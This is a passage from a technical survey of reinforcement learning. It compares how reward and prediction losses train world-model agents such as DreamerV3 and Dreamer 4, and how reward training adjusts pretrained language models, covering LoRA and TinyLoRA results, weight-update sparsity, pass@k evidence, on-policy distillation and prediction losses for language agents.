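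The actor and critic learn from simulated sequences of about 15 steps that start from states in the agent's stored experience. The world model predicts codes and rewards without generating frames, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond the last step. The table compares the signals that reach each part with those in the 2018 agent.

| Part | 2018 car-racing agent | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Reconstruction | Reconstruction, predictability of the codes, reward and value prediction |
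| Recurrent network | Prediction of the next code | The same losses as the encoder |
| Policy | Episode score, by evolution | Policy gradient on simulated sequences |

Reward therefore does train the DreamerV3 world model, but as something to predict. The policy gradient reaches only the actor.

Short sequences that start from real states also give the model's errors less time to build up. If the actor learns to exploit an error, it will probably try the same behaviour in the real environment, where the agent records what happens and trains the model on it. The 2018 agent's world model was not corrected this way, because it learned only once, from random play.

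### Removing reward or reconstruction

To find out which signals shaped the world model's features, Hafner and colleagues trained two versions on 14 varied tasks. One blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction, and the other blocked those from reconstruction. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients. They contrast this with most earlier agents, which relied on reward and value gradients for their features.

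The reward gradients are not always useful. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that blocking them in DreamerV2, the previous version, improved results on 15 tasks, worsened results on 22 and made no difference on 18. The paper suggests that features not tied to the rewards seen so far may carry over better to new situations.

Without reconstruction, the loss still favours codes that are easy to predict, and much less stops those codes from losing information. Some of the damage may come from this preference for predictable codes rather than from any weakness in the reward signal, so the test does not quite isolate learning from reward.

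### Results by size

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 at six sizes, with 12, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 million weights, on Crafter, a simplified relative of the game Minecraft, and on a task from DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. Larger agents scored steadily higher and needed less experience, with no change to the learning rate or other settings. More updates per step of experience also helped.

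On two sets of robot-control tasks, however, the agent with 12 million weights did as well as the one with 200 million, according to an earlier version of the study, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

All the parts were enlarged together, so the experiment does not show which of them benefited from the extra size. DreamerV3 also uses normalisation layers and trains its critic by classification, two of the changes that helped larger critics in agents without a world model. Its results are good evidence that the whole combination can be scaled up, but weaker evidence that prediction alone made this possible.

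The actor is no longer tiny, either. Based on the layer sizes, the actor in the agent with 200 million weights has more than 10 million, all trained by the policy gradient. That is only about a twentieth of the agent, but it is over 10,000 times as many as the 2018 controller had, and well above the size at which Ha and Schmidhuber expected credit assignment to become an obstacle. The result does not directly contradict them, because a world model that supplies good features and unlimited practice makes the actor's task easier.

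DreamerV3 had to find a diamond in Minecraft and earned 1 point for each of 12 milestones along the way. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. DreamerV3's average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, none of which found a diamond. Hafner and colleagues report, though, that by the end of training DreamerV3 still found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

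### Dreamer 4

The next version returned to a stricter separation, at a much larger scale. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), the world model has 2 billion weights, 400 million in a compressor and 1.6 billion in a Transformer that predicts what happens next. The agent, Dreamer 4, learns Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never acts in the game during training. It learns in three phases:

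1. The compressor learns to reconstruct frames with parts hidden, and the Transformer learns to recover clean codes from noisy ones, given the player's actions.
2. New heads learn to predict the human players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. These losses also adjust the Transformer, which continues to predict video.
3. The Transformer is frozen. Reinforcement learning on simulated sequences trains only the policy head and a new value head.

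In the last phase, reward trains a small part of the network, which has already learned to imitate people. Training the whole Transformer in this phase helped only slightly more and required more compute.

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model of images and text, learned to imitate the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4's features also worked better than Gemma's when both agents were trained only by imitation, which supports the idea that predicting video produces features useful for acting. Reinforcement learning then improved Dreamer 4, with larger gains on the harder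 milestones.

Dreamer 4 cannot collect new experience, so it cannot find and correct the errors in its world model that its policy exploits. Two parts of its design reduce this risk. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy, and therefore mostly in situations that the recordings cover. The world model also learns from an ordinary sample of the recordings, while imitation uses only sequences in which a player completed a task. A world model trained mainly on successes would predict success too often.

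A person who tried 16 tasks inside the simulation, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, could complete 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the simulation uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

### World models without reconstruction

Reconstruction can favour irrelevant detail in a world model too, as Ha and Schmidhuber found. Their compressor reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the side walls in Take Cover, but failed to reproduce important road tiles in the racing game. They suggested also training the compressor to predict reward, as Dreamer later did, but noted that this might make the features harder to reuse for other tasks.

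Two agents from 2026 keep most of DreamerV3 but replace reconstruction with losses on features. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) trains the recurrent network to predict the encoder's features for the next frame. Its loss is a negative cosine similarity with a stopped gradient, much as in SPR, but it does not use a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Instead, the predicting layers have a higher learning rate so that they keep up with the features.

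They tested the agent on Crafter, whose score combines the success rates sᵢ, in per cent, for a list of achievements:

score = exp(average of ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Raising an achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum of logarithms, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds only 0.10. The score therefore favours agents that unlock many different achievements.

| Agent | Crafter score |
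|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| DreamerV3 without reconstruction | 3.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward gradients blocked | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP without L_dyn and L_rep | 6.3% |
| MuDreamer, which predicts actions and values | 7.3% |
| DreamerPro, which compares altered images | 4.7% |

Predicting features made up for removing reconstruction. The difference between 16.2% and 14.5% is too small to show that feature prediction works better than reconstruction, and Dreamer-CDP earned less total reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 compared with 11.7). Blocking the gradients from reward prediction lowered the score by 3.5 points, so the world model learned most of what it needed from the other losses. When the agent no longer learned to predict its codes, the score was 6.3% (fifth row), so feature prediction was not enough either.

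Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, match the world model's state to the encoder's features for the same frame:

L = Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

C_ij is the correlation across a batch between feature i computed from the state and feature j from the encoder. The first sum makes matching features agree. The second, weighted by α, discourages duplicate features, much as R2R2's penalty does. This loss prevents collapse without random image shifts, which many similar agents need and which can push a small object out of view.

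R2-Dreamer was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 robot-control tasks and 50 manipulation tasks, and it trained 1.59 times faster because it had no decoder. Morihira and colleagues also made a harder set of tasks by shrinking the objects that matter, such as the target a robot arm has to reach. R2-Dreamer did substantially better than the other agents on these tasks. This is what we would expect if reconstruction neglects small objects, but the comparable scores on ordinary tasks suggest that the neglect often does little harm.

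### States the model never sees

A better loss cannot help with situations missing from the data. Random driving collects most of the data needed to learn a racetrack, but random play in Minecraft never gets near a diamond. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent explores, improves its world model on the new data, trains its controller and explores again. They also suggested rewarding the agent for reaching places where the model predicts badly. DreamerV3 follows the loop, but it relies on the task's rewards to guide exploration, apart from a small bonus for random actions.

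Even this was not enough for Minecraft in its normal form, where breaking a block can require holding down a button for 400 steps. With 25 actions, a random policy would do this with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. DreamerV3's world model could learn from every frame, but that would not have produced the first broken block, so Hafner and colleagues made blocks break within a few steps.

Dreamer 4 avoids the problem by learning from people who already know how to play, so it depends on what they recorded. A version of its world model trained only on Minecraft's ordinary landscape predicted poorly in the Nether, an underground region of lava and red rock. Its designers then added video of the Nether and another region, the End, without records of the players' actions there. In these two regions, the new model's pixel accuracy was 76% of the way from that of a model trained without any action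 records to that of a model trained with all of them. Video of a place was therefore enough for the model to apply much of what it had learned about actions elsewhere.

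## Large pretrained models adjusted by reward

In Dreamer 4's last phase of training, a Transformer with 1.6 billion weights stayed frozen while reward trained a small part of the agent. Language models follow a similar order on a larger scale. Text prediction first trains a network with billions of weights on trillions of tokens, and reward then adjusts that network. Reward no longer has to train a large network from random weights, but it is less clear how much reward must change a network that already works, and whether it can add abilities that the network did not learn from prediction.

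### An auxiliary loss used first

Like an auxiliary loss, text prediction teaches a network features that reward would teach slowly or not at all. UNREAL trained on its reward and auxiliary losses at the same time, whereas a language model usually spends most of its training on prediction alone and then trains on reward alone.

Language model pretraining differs from UNREAL's auxiliary prediction tasks at the output layer. UNREAL's prediction heads were separate from its action head, so good features did not by themselves make it act well. A language model uses the same probabilities to predict the next token and to choose which token to output. Learning to predict therefore trains the policy as well as the features, much as imitating human players did for AlphaStar, and the model can solve some problems before it receives any reward.

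Reward training depends on these early successes. In the simplest form of GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, the advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average of r

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO uses the average reward instead of a value function, so it avoids the bootstrapped targets that caused much of the trouble in large critics. Most of the network's training also used fixed text with fixed targets.

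Once prediction stops, nothing in the reward stops the model from forgetting what it learned. Many runs therefore add a penalty, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, write as:

objective = average of [ R − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

R is the reward, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the new policy π close to that copy. Some runs omit the penalty.

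### Changes of rank 1

LoRA makes it possible to measure how large an adjustment reward needs. To each fixed weight matrix W, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and the rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training changes only 8,192 numbers.

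Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. The main reward experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH set. The team chose Llama because Qwen models had already been trained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reward adds. The team searched for the best learning rate in each setting, and LoRA's was about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. At its best rate, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning to within noise.

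A larger experiment used DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder collection, to train Qwen3-8B-Base. Full fine-tuning and LoRA at different ranks produced almost identical learning curves and almost identical scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Both kinds of training also led the model to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and backtracked.

Under supervised training on large datasets, low-rank LoRA fell behind after a number of steps that depended on its rank, as if it had run out of capacity. We would expect this difference from the earlier bit counts. Thinking Machines also predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but did not run that experiment.

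### Thirteen trained numbers

Even rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million weights in an 8-billion-weight model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W itself, and the main experiments used the top two. Each P is a fixed random 2-by-2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many layers can share. Adjusting a single v shifts weights throughout the network, so training 13 numbers changed far more than 13 weights.

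The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, and separately by imitating worked solutions:

| Trained numbers | Trained by reward | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, although the run included about 90,000 graded attempts. Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained weights.

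The size of the gain depends on the baseline. This report uses 76%, which the paper's text gives as the starting point for both methods. But a table in the paper lists 76.0% for the untrained 3-billion-weight model and 88.2%, a figure from an earlier project, for the 7-billion-weight one. The table also shows that training 13 parameters on MATH problems raised the GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.8%. The gain is therefore 15 points from the lower baseline but less than 4 from the higher one. Reward beats supervised training by 8 points either way, but if the higher baseline is right, the supervised run lowered the model's score.

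Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The next table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K and AIME, after training on MATH.

| Model | Untrained | About 200 trained numbers | About 100,000 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

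Training about 200 parameters was enough for most of the gain in the two models that already followed instructions, but for only 29% of it in the third. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training with reward mostly changed the style of the solutions, for instance by making them longer.

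Like the July 2026 reply to the bit counts, they suggest that supervised training needs more room because the model also has to learn details that do not affect success, whereas in learning from reward these details tend to cancel out over many attempts. However, the supervised runs imitated text from another source, while the reward runs used the model's own attempts, so the comparison cannot show whether the difference comes from the kind of signal or the source of the text.

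### Which weights change

Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change, but training on reward leaves many as they were. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reward training with seven algorithms, some of which learn from human preferences instead of checked answers. Reward training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, to within 0.00001, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

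Training on reward changed only 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights, but that is still about 94 billion, and the rewards in that run carried at most 5.3 million bits of information. The changes were spread over almost all layers and were nearly full rank. This is consistent with the success of rank-1 LoRA, because an update can have high rank even when a low-rank update would also work.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with two algorithms, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. More than 90% of the weights ended with the same values as in the full run, and scores were as good or slightly better, so the improvement did not require changing the frozen weights. But the method cannot save any training, because finding out which weights to freeze takes a complete run.

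The number format explains part of the sparsity. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding. A weight of 0.1 has to move by about 0.0004 before its bfloat16 value changes, which takes roughly 130 updates in the same direction at a typical learning rate of 0.000003. Training software accumulates these small updates in a more precise copy of the weights, but many never add up to enough to change the bfloat16 value.

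Using a test designed for this format, Zhu and colleagues found that reward training left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and the share of changed weights grew during a run. The number of unchanged weights therefore depends partly on the learning rate and the length of training.

The pretrained network evidently also influences which weights reward can change, so rounding is only part of the explanation. In one block of a 1.5-billion-weight model, the sets of weights changed by five runs with different data and algorithms had an overlap of about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.44 expected by chance.

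### Old abilities or new ones

A 26-byte change is too small to contain instructions for arithmetic, so training with reward in that experiment must mostly have helped the model use what it already knew. Researchers disagree about whether reward can do more than this.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

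1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reward training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after reward training it solves A in 90% and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

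Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained by reward solved more problems than their base models when both were allowed few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Six reward-training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model widened the range of problems solved.

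More recent studies have found similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reward training raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), after reward training, a small Qwen model solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong when always choosing its most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts.

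Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 AIME problems to test which parts of a solution account for the improvement. They let a base model write each solution and used the RL-trained model's token only where the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, more than halved its accuracy. The trained model had learned where a check was useful, which the fixed rule did not capture.

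They also measured the range of problems solved, in a separate run:

| Qwen3-4B | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reward training | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The combination of the two models solved more problems at 256 attempts than the trained model alone, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. Reward training had made the model's solutions more alike, and the result suggests that a model can make better choices without losing this variety.

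### Evidence that reward can add abilities

The clearest case that reward training can add new abilities comes from a task the base model could not do at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small programming language based on an old puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tapes they carry. In one family of problems, the model must write a program that accepts tapes containing a given sequence of colours. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. After reward training on 742 other problems from the family, it solved all 100.

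Training could not start with a pass-or-fail reward, because no attempt earned it. The team first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 updates, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct, but those few successes were enough to switch to a pass-or-fail reward. The success rate then stayed below 1% for about 450 updates before rising suddenly to nearly 100%. Had the team stopped after 400 updates, they would have concluded that reward could not teach the task. On a second task, simulating bouncing balls, trained skills carried over to harder and combined versions, but much less to problems that required a different kind of solution.

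Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled what the base model had seen by pretraining 100-million-parameter networks on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the networks with GRPO on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

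Training with reward on problems of up to 10 operations raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems far beyond the model's range did not bring such gains.

The model also needed some exposure to the subject matter during pretraining. Training with reward taught it to solve problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when 1% of the pretraining data used that setting, but not when 0.1% or less did.

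This reconciles much of the conflicting evidence. Standard mathematics and programming problems resemble a great deal of pretraining text, so reward adds little at large k. Reward can extend a model's abilities when the problems are just beyond its reach and occasional successes provide a signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that the problems that most require new reasoning often give no signal, and argues for working up to them through easier ones.

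Evidence from agents supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent's best score in two attempts exceeded its base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would catch up. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' test, the base model was still behind at 128 attempts and caught up only at 256.

Longer training can also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. When the researchers continued for 2,000 updates after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure that ignored formatting. This shows that reward improved the model's mathematics, but not that the base model was unable to solve the newly solved problems.

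### What mathematics results can show

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. In five of the six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one sound solution, so luck does not explain most of its successes in that small sample. The overall pattern was the same on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing.

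Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what mathematics a model saw in pretraining. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, it may be combining skills or recalling a similar solution. Either way, reward did not have to create the ability, but the result is little evidence of what reward could do in a less familiar subject.

Whether a solution is new to a model is also a matter of degree, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so no text lies strictly outside the base model's distribution. A solution with a probability of one in a billion is unavailable in practice, and if training on intermediate problems makes it likely, most people would say that the model has learned something. This counts against an argument, summarised in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that reward cannot extend a model's reasoning because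 it never introduces token choices from outside that distribution.

### Rewards for single steps

Many of the tests above gave one reward per solution. Suppose a solution has five steps and the third contains a mistake. A pass-or-fail reward gives every token the same negative advantage, so it also discourages the two correct steps before the mistake. A process reward scores each step separately, which helps locate the mistake.

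Zhang, Neubig and Yue could check steps exactly because a program generated each problem from a graph of its calculations. Adding this check to the reward improved accuracy and made the model less likely to reach right answers through faulty steps. Real math problems rarely come with such a graph, so someone has to mark the steps or train another model to mark them, and the policy may learn to exploit the marking model's errors. Programming is easier because test cases already provide partial credit, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

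### A teacher's score for every token

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token of a solution that the student has written. The advantage of a token y is:

A = log π_teacher(y) − log π_student(y)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gives it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69. Unlike ordinary distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's solutions, this method corrects the mistakes the student tends to make.

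Thinking Machines illustrates this with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a small model treated as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases that began the mistaken reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from those phrases.

The 50- to 100-fold reduction in computation in Thinking Machines' experiment doesn't count the computation used to train the teacher by reward. It therefore applies only to training a second model on a strategy that the teacher has already found.

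The Qwen3 Technical Report compares the two methods in conditions closer to normal use. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, reward training reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (one graphics processor running for an hour), while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800, about a tenth of the compute. Thinking Machines used a basic set-up of on-policy distillation to raise a model from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates.

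A denser training signal also seems to need a larger adjustment to the model. In that set-up, LoRA at rank 32 trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after supervised training and by 6% after distillation, whereas rank 1 had been enough for training by reward. Some of the 6% gap may have carried over from the supervised phase.

The student must already write suitable solutions some of the time, since the teacher can only score what the student writes. Thinking Machines therefore began with supervised training on 400,000 examples, which can teach the student to write text it would otherwise almost never produce. On-policy distillation can also restore lost behaviour. Training a model on a company's internal documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the model's earlier version raised the score to 83% without erasing the new knowledge.

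### Prediction losses for language agents

Language agents that use websites or software tools face longer tasks, often with no reliable reward. But every action produces an observation, such as a new page or an error message. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these observations as prediction targets in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*.

They started with recordings of experts. At each recorded state, the agent also tried several actions of its own and recorded what followed. It then learned to predict the next state from the current state and the action:

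L = −Σ log p(next state | state, action)

The states are text, so the loss is ordinary token prediction and needs no extra head. The agent then learned to imitate the experts. In a second method, self-reflection, the model compared the outcomes and wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, then trained on both the explanation and the action.

The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on five of the eight benchmarks.

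| Task | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld, experiments | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite, websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation on all eight benchmarks with each of three models. Part of the advantage could come from the extra experience rather than from predicting it. A partial check used the same experience to train the model to prefer the expert's action to its own. This reached 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, both lower than with prediction, although training collapsed early and these are the best scores from before the collapse.

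The team then applied GRPO for the same number of updates from each starting point, on three benchmarks with reliable rewards. Agents that had first learned to predict or reflect finished ahead of those that had only imitated. Agents that went straight to reward training did worst, and their training was unstable. Here prediction works like an auxiliary loss applied before reward training, and its benefit lasts through that training.

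Later work trains on prediction and reward together. Predicting whole observations has the same problem here as reconstructing pixels, because much of the text on a web page, such as product names and ID numbers, has no bearing on the next action. *Model What Matters* (2026) found that predicting whole observations sometimes did worse than reward alone, while predicting only the parts relevant to future decisions brought consistent gains. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), choosing prediction targets for their effect on decisions raised success rates by up to 6.3 points over predicting the next observation.

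*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) instead changes the loss from −log p to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. This shrinks the gradient that raises the token's score from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For a random ID number with a p of 0.001, the gradient falls from 0.999 to 0.001, so the model learns very little from it. For a token with a p of 0.5, it falls only from 0.5 to 0.25. The drawback is that important tokens with a low p also have little influence. The method drops tokens that the model already predicts well, and uses only selected steps.

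### Pretrained visual encoders in robotics

Robots can be trained in a similar way, with an encoder that learns from large collections of images and a small controller that learns from reward, using the encoder's features. In *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, Xiao, Radosavovic and others (2022) trained an encoder to fill in hidden parts of images, froze it, and trained controllers for simulated robots by reinforcement learning. Success rates were up to 80 percentage points higher than with an encoder trained on labeled images.

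A frozen encoder is not always the best choice. Hansen and others (2022) found that a small encoder trained from scratch with image augmentation was competitive with frozen encoders pretrained on much larger datasets. Majumdar and others (2023) compared pretrained encoders on 17 tasks and found that none was best on all of them, but that adapting an encoder to the task improved results substantially. Unlike a language model, a visual encoder supplies features but no policy, so the controller still has to find its first reward by trial and error or learn from demonstrations.
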